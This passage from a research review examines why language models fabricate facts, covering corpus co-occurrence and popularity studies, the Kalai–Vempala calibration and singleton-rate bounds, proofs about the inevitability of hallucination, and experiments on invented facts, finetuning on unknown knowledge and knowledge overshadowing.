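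Basketball was the exception. For Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, the fame of a player's birth city predicted accuracy better (0.26 and 0.32) than co-occurrence did (0.14 and 0.07). Ni and colleagues suggest that players and their birthplaces appear together in too few articles for weaker models to learn the connection. Guessing would also produce this result, because a model that names a big city whenever it is unsure will be right about players from big cities.

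They also argue that accuracy depends on both the raw count and how much of the information about the subject involves the answer. Their measure, relation specificity, divides the co-occurrence of subject and answer by the subject's own popularity. Suppose two films each share 10 articles with their directors, but one film has pages in 20 languages and the other in 100. Their specificities are 10/20 = 0.5 and 10/100 = 0.1. Among questions with similar co-occurrence, the models were more accurate on the half with higher specificity.

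This is hard to reconcile with the partial correlations, which link more famous films and songs with more right answers. At equal co-occurrence, higher specificity just means a less famous subject. The groups may have been so wide that the half with higher specificity also had more co-occurrence.

Unlike most studies, *Popular but Wrong* also compares the wrong answers with the right ones. These are the ranges for the five open models:

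| Questions | Wrong answers more famous than the right one | Wrong answers that co-occur with the subject more than the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Film directors | 48–64% | 5–10% |
| Song performers | 44–60% | 9–16% |
| Players' birthplaces | 69–79% | 33–47% |

Few of these models' errors on films and songs fit co-occurrence bias. For four of the six models, at least half of the wrong directors shared no Wikipedia article with the film. ChatGPT's errors fit somewhat better, since about 20% to 40% of its wrong answers co-occurred with the subject of the question more often than the right answers did. The high figures for basketball are again partly due to low counts. In ChatGPT's failures, the right city typically shared only one article with the player, so a famous city that shared two would have a higher count.

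Ni and colleagues conclude that wrong answers tend to be more popular than right ones. The evidence from films and songs is weaker than it looks, because a wrong director picked at random from the same pool would be more famous than the real one about half the time. ChatGPT's wrong directors were mostly obscure. They had pages in a median of 5 languages, compared with 21 for the real directors. The preference for famous answers is clear for birthplaces.

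The model's answer was more likely to be right when it was closely associated with the subject, the opposite of what we would expect if models usually went wrong by substituting a word that often appears with the subject. Using only this co-occurrence, Ni and colleagues correctly sorted 88% of the film answers into right and wrong, compared with 82% using the probability the model gave its answer. On basketball, co-occurrence did worse than the model's probability (62% against 69%). *QuCo-RAG* (2025) applies a similar idea in a system that looks for further information when statistics from the pretraining corpus suggest that the model may be unreliable.

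Wrong answers that are strongly associated with the subject can be especially misleading, because ChatGPT's errors on films and songs tended to have higher confidence when they co-occurred more with the subject (partial correlations of 0.50 and 0.66). The link was weaker in the other models and mostly absent on basketball. Ni and colleagues describe all their findings as correlational.

A name's fame can also lead a model to a wrong answer when it has the right information. According to *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), models asked which of two things is larger often ignore the figures they give for each. The study tests whether they favour the more popular name, the name that comes first or the one more closely associated with largeness, as Mount Everest is with "tallest". It measures that association with a general-purpose map of word meanings, not with corpus counts.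 *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) finds that OLMo 2 relies on frequency early in training, within the first 1,000 steps. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested 22 models on multiple-choice questions and found that they picked a popular but wrong option 66% of the time under one method of choosing the wrong options. These results are about how well known a name is, not how often it appears with the subject.

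### Corpora that anyone can search

For some models, researchers can now search the actual training data instead of a stand-in. *OLMoTrace* (2025) matches the output of OLMo models against all their training data, which is about 3.2 billion documents for the largest OLMo 2 model. Searching for exact words still causes errors, because "Buffalo" can be a city, an animal or a football team, and an article about the team may call it "the Bills" or just "the team". To address this, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) used software in *LMEnt* to label the people, places and things mentioned in English Wikipedia, including indirect mentions. They trained 12 models with up to 1 billion weights on the same text.

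Even with these cleaner counts, the number of passages that mention both subject and answer tracked accuracy better than page views or the count for either name alone did. Larger models were more accurate on facts with at least 100 such passages, but barely more accurate on rarer ones. Frequency did not fully determine whether a model would know a fact, however. During training, the largest model learned some facts it had seen ten times or fewer and forgot some it had seen more than 1,000 times. It was also more accurate on very frequent facts when the passages named both the subject and the answer instead of using phrases like "the 47th president".

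An experiment by Gottesman and colleagues goes against a simple version of co-occurrence bias. They gave the model a false statement, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and then had it complete a sentence about the capital of France. Under that bias, the model should repeat a false answer more readily if the answer often appears with France, but it did so less readily. Perhaps the model had already learned some other connection between the two names. The frequency with which the true answer appeared with the subject mattered most, and rare pairs were the easiest to override.

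The best corpus evidence for association comes from *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025). In one example, OLMo-7B has to name a successful singer from New York whose name starts with "El". Elvis Crespo would be correct, but the model may produce Elton John, who is not from New York. Adding a sentence that says the singer never watched *The Lion King* makes Elton John more likely, although it gives no reason to choose him. He wrote songs for the film, so his name and its title often appear together.

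To test this on a larger scale, Sun and colleagues took false outputs and searched each prompt for the words that most reliably brought the same falsehood back. They kept these trigger words, replaced the rest of the prompt with random or machine-written text, and ran the model again. With half the prompt kept, the falsehood returned 42.5% of the time in OLMo-7B. They then computed what share of the model's training documents containing the trigger words also contained the false output. Across their tests, this share correlated with how often the falsehood returned, with a coefficient of 0.72.

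That is strong evidence that some hallucinations follow associations in the corpus. It doesn't show how many do, because Sun and colleagues started from falsehoods and looked for the words most likely to reproduce them. They also didn't check whether the right answer appeared with the trigger words less often than the false one. Their account also allows for a different kind of error, including errors about rare facts, in which neither answer is strongly associated with the prompt and the choice between them is close to random.

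Models that describe images can also invent objects that usually accompany what is in the picture. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Who Brings the Frisbee*, give the example of InstructBLIP, which described a nonexistent frisbee in a photograph of a boy on a green field. They suggest that frisbees and green fields often occur together in the training images. In two models' descriptions, the real objects that most often appeared alongside invented ones were mostly scenery, such as trees, water and beaches. Simple changes to the picture or prompt, such as painting over one of these objects or asking about foreground and background separately, reduced the number of hallucinations, so the surroundings do seem to affect what a model invents. But the researchers did not count objects in the models' training data, and trees and water would often appear alongside invented objects anyway because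 so many photographs contain them.

In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) traced fabrications back to corpora and found different patterns for different kinds of error. Between 38% and 72% of the software package names that models invented appeared in a corpus, for example as the name of a file in someone's own project or of a function inside a real package. The 38% figure, for OLMo, is the only one based on a model's published training data. The others are based on corpora that the models may have learned from. When Llama models gave US senators the wrong college, the right one was often in the corpus, so the models had failed to recall a fact that was available.

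They also asked models to describe famous meetings between people whose lives never overlapped, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. For each of three models, they took 100 cases in which the model accepted the false premise and searched the corpora for the two names, which rarely appeared in the same document. The question itself paired the names, so word association in the training data can hardly explain why a model would accept these meetings.

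## Mathematical arguments that some fabrication is to be expected

Counting how often names appear in a corpus shows that models make more errors on rare facts, but not whether a better model trained on the same text would avoid those errors. Some researchers have approached this question with proofs that assume a corpus with no false statements and derive what a model trained on it would still get wrong.

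The main results come from Adam Kalai of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves a lower limit on how often a base model makes up certain kinds of facts. The 2025 paper with the invented dissertation titles extends the proof to models that answer questions and can abstain. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, is a revised version of that paper with the same main theorems.

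### Facts that follow no rule

A program that predicts text well can still be an unreliable source of facts. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch at Salumeria last Tuesday because of its good reviews. A phone keyboard that suggests words should treat such sentences as likely, because people often write them. But a program that makes up such sentences will nearly always write false ones, since very few combinations of person, food, place and day are true.

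Kalai and Vempala call facts of this kind arbitrary, because nobody can work them out from other facts. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives another example, the publication of *The Shining* in 1977. That year can't be worked out from a rule, so a model has to learn it from text that states it. Systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, follow from rules, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get them wrong.

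The limit depends on how many arbitrary facts the corpus leaves out. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this, which I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a corpus contains ten statements about birthdays. Four are about Einstein, two other people have two each, and two more have one each. The singleton rate is the number of people mentioned once divided by the number of statements, which here is 2/10, or 0.2. Turing's method estimates a 20% chance that the next birthday statement will be about someone new. Any of the ten statements could have come last, and the last one would have been about someone new only if it was that person's only statement.

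From this, Kalai and Vempala derive a bound that holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The hallucination rate is the share of generated texts that contain a false statement, and n is the number of documents in the corpus. If half of all posts about people's lunches report a fact that appears nowhere else in the corpus, a calibrated model will make up about half of the lunches it describes.

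Even a corpus the size of the web contains many facts that appear only once. Obituaries and the minutes of public meetings are full of them, and developers remove duplicates. In many kinds of data, the share of items that appear once also stays about the same as the dataset grows.

### From writing text to judging it

The 2025 paper has a more general argument, which compares writing text with judging it. Imagine a test in which a program has to label texts as valid or false. Half of the texts are valid, and they come up as often as they do in the large body of true text from which the corpus is a sample. The other half are false texts picked at random. Any language model can take this test without further training. It accepts a text if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false texts, and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

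error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid texts and δ measures miscalibration. The error rate is the share of the model's own output that is false.

The factor of two comes from how the test is composed. Each false text that the model accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|. The text therefore adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.

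Now suppose the model wrongly rejects some valid texts, which make up 20% of real text and so 10% of the test. If the model is calibrated, about 20% of what it writes also falls below the threshold. Very little of that can be valid, because there are at most |V| valid texts below the threshold and the model gives each one a probability of at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of the 20% must therefore be false, so the rate of false output is again about twice the misclassification rate.

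For example, if the corpus never mentions a person's birthday and we ignore abstention, a model with no other information gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the true one, which makes up half the test. The misclassification rate is therefore 1/2, and the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

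### Why base models tend to be calibrated

In a talk about the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala summed up the theorem by saying that a model that can't distinguish valid from invalid text will hallucinate. He pointed out that this summary is not exact, because a model that always answers "I don't know" never hallucinates. The theorem is consistent with such a model because the model is badly calibrated, which makes δ large.

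In the usual example of calibration, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%. The theorem requires a weaker form of calibration, measured by δ, the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does. A model can have a δ of zero without any knowledge, by giving every text the same probability.

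Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. Suppose 60% of a model's output lies above the threshold but only 50% of real text does. Multiplying the probabilities above the threshold by two-thirds, then rescaling all of them to sum to one, brings the 60% down to 50%. It also lowers the average penalty by about 0.02, so the penalty was not yet at a minimum. More generally, δ is the slope of the penalty as this multiplier changes, and the slope is zero at a minimum. This assumes that the network is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

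It also assumes that the model does well on real text in general, not only on its corpus. A model that memorised the corpus and repeated random passages from it would have a very low training penalty and would never write anything false. But it would give no probability to true statements outside the corpus, so its δ would be about as large as the singleton rate, and the two would cancel out. Kalai and colleagues don't count this as a counterexample, because such a model fails at the basic task of modelling language.

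Measurements suggest that real base models are fairly well calibrated. In OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the base model's probabilities on a multiple-choice exam closely matched how often its answers were right, and the match worsened after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala note that their theorem uses a different kind of calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) comes closer to that kind because it looks at the meaning of open-ended answers. It found base models "remarkably calibrated", but it used only four datasets and one type of calibration.

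### The bound for birthdays

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues replace the misclassification rate with a quantity researchers can count. They assume that each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a set of options and independently of all other answers, and that "I don't know" is also a valid response. In the main step of the proof, the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) explains that the trained model can't depend on answers missing from its corpus, so those answers might as well have been picked after training. No training method could therefore do better than chance on them.

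If there are N training examples and every question has at least |E| wrong answers, then with a probability of at least 99%

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a singleton rate of 20% for birthdays. That figure is hypothetical, since they did not measure it in a real corpus. There are 364 wrong dates for each person, so the second term is 2/364, or about 0.005. The third term depends heavily on the number of examples:

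| Training examples | Third term | Lower bound on the error rate, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.42 | Below zero, so uninformative |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.08 |
| 10 million | 0.042 | 0.15 |
| 1 billion | 0.005 | 0.19 |

The bound can't be much higher than this, because with 10 million examples Kalai and colleagues can construct a calibrated model with an error rate of at most about 0.204. The model memorises every answer in the corpus and guesses a date at random for everyone else. For the capitals of countries, which models rarely get wrong, the singleton rate is zero because every capital appears many times, and the bound is uninformative.

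These error rates are averages over questions that are asked as often as they appear in the training data. A user who asks only about obscure people would get false answers more often, and one who asks about Einstein would get hardly any.

These arguments also apply to answers sampled at random from a model. Suppose that in the training data, a tenth of the questions about each person's birthday are answered "I don't know" and the rest are answered with the date. Asked about someone new, a calibrated model will abstain 10% of the time and spread the other 90% over 365 dates, at about 0.25% each. Sampling from it therefore gives a false date about 90% of the time, whereas always choosing the most probable complete answer would make it abstain every time. Adding abstentions to the training data is thus not enough to prevent fabrication, but how developers use the model's probabilities can greatly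 affect how often it occurs.

### "Her mind" and "his mind"

Models can also make errors because they cannot represent a pattern, however clear it is in the corpus. Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the two before it. Kalai and colleagues consider two sentences that begin "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The first should end with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". Both beginnings end with "out of", so a trigram model must give the next word the same probabilities in both cases. If it chooses "her" 70% of the time, it is wrong in 30% of the sentences about the woman and 70% of those about the man. The average error rate is 50%, and no other split would lower it.

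More data would not help a trigram model, though a model that looked back further could get both sentences right.

The same theorem applies to the program that completes sentences about Canada by counting. If it looks only at the name "Canada", it can't distinguish a question about the capital from one about the largest city. When both questions are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. This part of the mathematics fits the word-association explanation best, but it describes a program that ignores most of the question, which a modern model doesn't do.

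Modern models can represent some things badly too. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. One likely reason is that models receive the word as tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

### What is left for word association to explain

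The birthday theorem shows that fabrication doesn't require misleading word associations. The dates are random and nothing in the corpus suggests a wrong one, but the model still produces false dates.

The proofs don't require next-token prediction. They use only the probability distribution over whole texts, and any such distribution can be written as a product of next-word probabilities. The Nature version of the 2025 paper refers to "next-word pretraining" throughout, but next-word prediction there means only writing the distribution as this product, so the mathematics is unchanged. Kalai and Vempala leave room for one exception. A real network can do only limited computation per token, so it might start a sentence that it can't complete truthfully.

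The theorems bound how often a model is wrong but don't predict which wrong answer it will give, so they don't show that associations are harmless. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday could pick a date at random or use the birthday of a person with a similar name, and the error rate would be about the same.

The singleton theorem also leaves many errors unexplained, including some of the best-known ones. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to invent references to books and articles that the corpus mentions more than once. They expect most publications to meet that condition, since even an uncited paper tends to appear on its author's CV, on a university website and in several indexes. The title of Kalai's dissertation is probably also on more than one web page, yet three chatbots got it wrong. BLOOM also missed many quiz questions whose subject and answer appeared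 together in about ten documents.

Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may fabricate references because they lack the capacity to store so many titles along with everything else. Kalai and colleagues similarly suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Both explanations are plausible, but neither paper tests them or counts how often references appear in a corpus. Misleading associations could also cause some of these errors, and the theorems don't rule that out.

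### Doubts about the assumptions

The most important assumption in the 2024 proof is what Kalai and Vempala call regularity. In its simplest form, it means that after training, every statement missing from the corpus is equally likely to be true. This is not quite right even for statements about what someone ate for lunch, because some people eat the same thing every day. Kalai and Vempala accept that a model could learn such habits and hallucinate less. The assumption fits birthplaces less well, because a model that always guesses a big city will sometimes be right. In such cases word associations can reduce errors, since a person's name is often a clue to where they were born.

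The 2024 bound also requires far more possible falsehoods than facts, a reasonable assumption for lunches and references but not for birthdays. With 364 false dates for each true one, its third term is 300/364, or 0.82, so the bound is negative unless more than 82% of the birthday statements are singletons. The birthday example works only with the later theorem, where the corresponding term is 2/364.

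*Innovation* (2026) examines when the 2024 bound stops being informative. If the facts missing from the corpus are not all equally probable, the error term grows with the number of documents, and in a large enough corpus it can exceed the share of facts that are missing. The paper also distinguishes the conclusion that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate from the conclusion that its hallucination rate is close to the share of facts missing from its corpus.

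Whether a model is calibrated depends on how one groups statements. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* points out that if all statements are in one group, a model can be calibrated while giving every statement the same probability. The finer the groups, the closer the model has to come to the true probabilities. Kalai and Vempala define calibration by the facts a text expresses, not its exact words, and acknowledge that this would be too hard to compute for many models. They also acknowledge that real documents, which contain many overlapping facts, might allow lower hallucination rates than the simplified documents they analyze. According to Kalai and colleagues, later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the predicted link between hallucination, singletons and calibration.

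### Is hallucination inevitable?

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make a broader claim that covers all language models, calibrated or not. They use a diagonal argument, a method Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list all the models that run within a reasonable time, at every stage of their training, and all possible questions. They then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on, so every model on the list is wrong about at least one question. To make every model wrong about infinitely many questions, they choose a correct answer to each question that differs from the answers of all the models up to that number on the list. For example, the correct answer to question 100 differs from the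 answers of the first 100 models.

The proof is valid, but its "correct answers" are chosen only to differ from the models' outputs and need not resemble any facts about the world. Xu and colleagues also allow only one correct output for each question and count every other output as a hallucination. This would usually include an abstention, which most people would not call a hallucination.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem and prove a slightly stronger version. They object that infinitely many questions can still, together, be very rare. Suppose that half of all users ask question 1, a quarter ask question 2, an eighth ask question 3, and so on. The infinitely many questions after the twentieth together make up only about one in a million of the questions asked.

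To show that the probability of hallucination can be made as low as one likes, Suzuki and colleagues describe a program called Rote Memorizer, which stores every question and answer in its training data and returns an empty string for any other question. With enough correct examples of the kind of question users ask, it will almost always have the answer. But the number of examples needed can be impractically large. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10²⁸ possible inputs of just 20 characters, and the guarantee relies on seeing nearly all the short inputs that users might type. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge this. They aim only to show, and do so convincingly, that the diagonal argument can't explain the hallucinations people encounter in practice, and that the causes must be in the data or the algorithms.

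Suzuki and colleagues' result is compatible with the birthday theorem, because with as much training data as their result assumes, there would be hardly any unseen questions. Suzuki and colleagues misread Kalai and Vempala's result as being about training data that differs from the real world. Kalai and Vempala assume that the training documents are a random sample of the text the model is supposed to match.

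Kalai and colleagues answer claims of inevitability more simply, by pointing out that a model can abstain. They describe a system that uses a database to answer questions such as the chemical symbol for gold, uses a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8, and otherwise says "I don't know". It never hallucinates, and it doesn't violate their bound because it isn't calibrated. Kalai and Vempala also warn against reading their result as proof that hallucination is inevitable, despite the "must" in their title. Their bound applies to calibrated models, and post-training can make a model less calibrated. In his talk, Vempala said that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucination.

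Chatbots still often guess when they could abstain. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. All three gave wrong answers, including "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The researchers blame this partly on grading that rewards guessing.

Another branch of theory studies the trade-off between validity and breadth. A system that answers only a fixed list of questions, for example, is reliable but very limited. In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan considered a program that sees more and more valid strings from an unknown language and has to produce new ones, with only a finite number of mistakes. According to *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026), this is possible for any countable collection of candidate languages, but a problem arises when the program also has to cover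 the whole language. Kalai and colleagues summarise this research as showing that, for many classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data will either produce invalid strings or fail to produce some of the valid ones. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* drops the requirement that mistakes eventually stop and limits only how often they occur, which makes the task possible for more collections of languages. These results concern abstract sets of strings, so they can't predict how many false birthdays a chatbot would have to give to answer questions about everyone in its corpus.

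## Controlled experiments with invented facts and misleading questions

A model that names Florence as Dante's birthplace may have learned where Dante was born, or only that the two names often appear together. Experiments can distinguish these possibilities in a way that corpus counts can't. Some experiments use invented facts, so that researchers control how the training text presents them. Others use questions in which a familiar association leads to the wrong answer.

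### Andoria, Copperton and the lion

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, invented 20 countries, a capital for each, and an animal that each capital is famous for. For example, Copperton is the capital of Andoria and is famous for its lion. They finetuned Llama 3 and Gemma models on these facts in one of two forms. The plain text states each fact in ten ways, such as "Copperton is the capital of Andoria". The indirect text leaves the model to infer the fact. One passage gives four cities different colours, with Copperton green, and then states that the capital of Andoria is green. The other indirect passages are multiple-choice questions whose answer is only a letter.

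The researchers used two ratios to test what the models had learned. The comparison ratio is the probability of "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is", divided by the probability of a random other city after the same words. The negation ratio is that same probability of "Copperton" divided by its probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not". Suppose a model gives Copperton a probability of 0.8 after "is" and another city 0.001, for a comparison ratio of 800. If it also gives Copperton 0.8 after "is not", the negation ratio is 1, and the model is producing the name whenever "Andoria" and "capital" appear, regardless of what the sentence says about them.

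Models trained on the plain text behaved this way, with high comparison ratios but negation ratios close to 1. Models trained on the indirect text had both ratios clearly above 1. Poor handling of the word "not" can't explain the difference, because the same pretrained models handled it well after training on the indirect text.

The difference also appeared when the models had to do something with the facts. These are the percentages of correct answers for Llama 3 8B:

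| Task | Example | Plain text | Indirect text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question | Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100 | 100 |
| Multiple choice | The same question with four options | 58.2 | 98.8 |
| Reversed question | Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| Combination with common knowledge | Which of two cities' famous animals runs faster? | 65.0 | 84.0 |
| Two-step question | Which animal is the capital city of Andoria famous for? | 38.8 | 92.5 |

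A larger model, Llama 3 70B, did no better with plain text. It scored 35.0% on the two-step questions after training on plain text and 91.2% after training on indirect text. The multiple-choice row deserves little weight because two of the three kinds of indirect passage are multiple-choice questions, and according to the paper's appendix, that score is meaningless for a model trained on them.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for where the models had stored the facts. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the layer below. The researchers undid the finetuning one layer at a time and checked which scores fell. After finetuning on plain text, scores on the simple questions depended on changes in the middle layers, while multiple-choice scores depended on changes in the lowest third. After finetuning on indirect text, both depended on the lowest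 third. The researchers therefore tried finetuning on plain text, resetting the upper two-thirds of the layers to their original state, and finetuning again. Two-step accuracy rose from 38.8% to 51.2%, still far below what finetuning on indirect text achieved.

The title contrasts co-occurrence with factual association, but the experiment doesn't completely separate them. Within one indirect passage, Andoria appears with four cities equally often. But Copperton appears in every passage about Andoria's capital, while any other city, if drawn at random, appears in only about 3 out of 19, so a program that counted shared passages would still choose Copperton. The indirect text does prevent the model from predicting the next word from the country's name alone, because to predict "green" it has to connect Andoria with Copperton and Copperton with its colour. The experiment therefore isolates the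 effect of how a text presents a fact. It shows that a model can give a right answer that it can't use elsewhere, but not that the wrong answers came from misleading associations, since the scores don't show which animals the models named instead.

The experiment also used finetuning on 40 facts with little variety in wording, whereas a pretraining corpus presents a well-known fact in far more ways. The advantage of indirect statements was smaller on real facts recently added to Wikipedia, but it remained. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 61.3% of multi-step questions after training on plain statements and 74.6% after training on indirect ones. Plain statements may therefore be a particular problem for facts that appear only a few times in a corpus, though the study did not test this by training a model from scratch.

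### More singletons, more fabrication

The singleton theorem predicts that a calibrated model will fabricate more when more of the facts in its corpus appear only once. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this by varying the singleton rate. They first trained bigram models, which choose each item based on the one before it, on lists from a film database. Each list gives an actor, a co-star, a film, and the film's director, genre and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated lists that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The 50% rate is consistent with the theorem, which subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate, because miscalibration also rose.

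They next finetuned T5 and GPT-2 models, which date from 2019, on invented biographies with seven details each, such as a birth date and an employer. Again, models hallucinated less when their training data had fewer singletons. The amount of training text stayed the same, so a lower singleton rate also meant fewer different people and more repetition of each. The experiment shows that the frequency of facts matters, but it can't separate the effect of singletons from the effect of repetition in general.

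The theorem also implies that a less calibrated model could hallucinate less. To make T5-Small overconfident, Miao and Kearns repeated a random 5% of the training examples ten times in the last third of training. With a singleton rate of about 28%, this cut the hallucination rate by roughly 40%. The model's accuracy in completing prompts about particular people's birthdays stayed about the same, whereas it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition.

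This hallucination rate is the share of false statements in biographies that the model writes unprompted. Repetition lowers it because the model more often writes facts it has learned well instead of ones it is unsure of. This does little to help someone who asks about a particular person, since the model can't answer by describing somebody else. The effect also depends on the type of model. In GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by only 8–10%. The link between singletons and fabrication held in every model tested, so it is more likely than the benefit of repetition to carry over to current models.

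### Finetuning on facts the model doesn't know

In both of these experiments, the models hallucinated about the facts they were learning. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether learning new facts also makes a model less accurate about facts it already knew. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model from 2023, and first tested what it knew. For each question they wrote ten prompts with different worked examples, and for each prompt they collected one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers, 170 in all. They called a fact unknown if none of the 170 answers was right (36% of the questions) and highly known if all ten greedy answers were right (24%).

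The researchers then finetuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When they stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes, it had learned them all and had become worse at questions outside the training set. When the training data contained only unknown facts, accuracy on highly known questions was 95.6% at the best stopping point and 55.8% at the end.

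A simple formula described the results well:

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned ÷ all training facts) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned ÷ all training facts)

When half the dataset was unknown to the model, learning that half lowered its accuracy from 43.0% to 38.8%. Accuracy also fell on other kinds of question, so learning where places are could worsen answers about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model was learning to give answers that its existing knowledge doesn't support.

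Replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know" prevented the damage. The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, and this accuracy stayed the same with longer training. However, the model also gave fewer right answers overall. The share of all test questions it answered correctly fell from 43% to about 36%, while the share it answered incorrectly fell from 57% to about 22%.

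The study used only PaLM 2-S, but *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. Qwen 2.5-1.5B's accuracy on known facts outside the training data peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned unknown facts. Accuracy did not fall this way when the training data contained only known facts.

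They dispute, however, that the cause is a habit of unsupported answering, because any set of unknown facts should then do similar harm. To test this, they taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names that resembled real ones, such as Bergadena, a mixture of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers that began with "Loc_". With a million new facts, the places with realistic names lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 points, and those with identifiers lowered it by no more than 4. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan.

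Their explanation is that similar names have similar representations inside the network. When training raises the score of "Greece" for Bergadena, it also raises that score for every other place, in proportion to how much their representations overlap. Milan's representation overlaps a lot with Bergadena's, while a random identifier's hardly does. Kaplan and colleagues tested this with intermediate names, made by replacing one or two pieces of a name-like word with pieces of an identifier. The more similar the names were to those of real cities before finetuning, the more the model forgot. With 10,000 facts, the losses were 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points, from least to most similar.

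The new experiment convincingly demonstrates interference between similar names, but it doesn't quite rule out the older explanation. A model could also learn to guess only when a question contains an identifier, which would not harm its answers about Milan. The experiment also covers only the relation between places and countries, so it doesn't directly explain why learning locations made PaLM 2-S worse at naming founders. Both causes could be at work. In either case, the model had the right answer before finetuning, so the errors don't come from facts missing from the corpus. They don't follow from co-occurrence counts either, because Bergadena and Milan need never appear in the same text.

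Developers can avoid much of the damage. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the Llama 3 team responded to such findings by choosing finetuning examples that matched what the model had learned in pretraining. Kaplan and colleagues instead penalise the model during finetuning when its predictions move away from those of an earlier copy, which reduced the drop from about 15 points to 2. On a more realistic set of instructions, where new facts are only incidental, ordinary finetuning caused a drop of 7.4 points and their method a drop of 1.7. The problem therefore also occurs outside the artificial setting, though it is smaller there.

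### When a common fact hides a rare one

A model can also confuse facts that share most of their wording. When asked for a famous singer in North Korea, it may name Kim Jong Un, as if the word "singer" were not there. Some researchers call this knowledge overshadowing. It requires two sets of training statements that share most of their words but differ in a few that determine the answer. Overshadowing occurs when a prompt contains the rarer set's distinguishing words but the model gives the more common set's answer.

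Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens built in this way. In different runs, one set was between 2 and 100 times as common as the other. To measure the effect, they divided the probability of the common answer where it is wrong by its probability where it is right. If the model gives the common answer to 30% of the rare prompts and 90% of the common ones, this relative hallucination rate R is 0.3/0.9, or 0.33. The results fitted the formula

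R = α × log(P/P₀)

where P is how many times more common one set is than the other, and α and P₀ are constants. Each doubling of P therefore adds the same amount to R, so going from 2:1 to 4:1 has as much effect as going from 50:1 to 100:1. R rose in the same way with the length of the shared wording relative to the deciding words, and with the size of the model. The formulas also predicted R for models finetuned on invented facts in ordinary English, with an average error of 8% of the actual rate.

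This experiment bears more directly on word association than any other experiment on training text. The researchers set the frequencies themselves, and the corpus contains both answers and nothing false, so the imbalance must cause the errors, not missing or false data. But random token sequences carry no meaning that could help a model tell the two sets apart, and real facts usually differ in more than a word or two.

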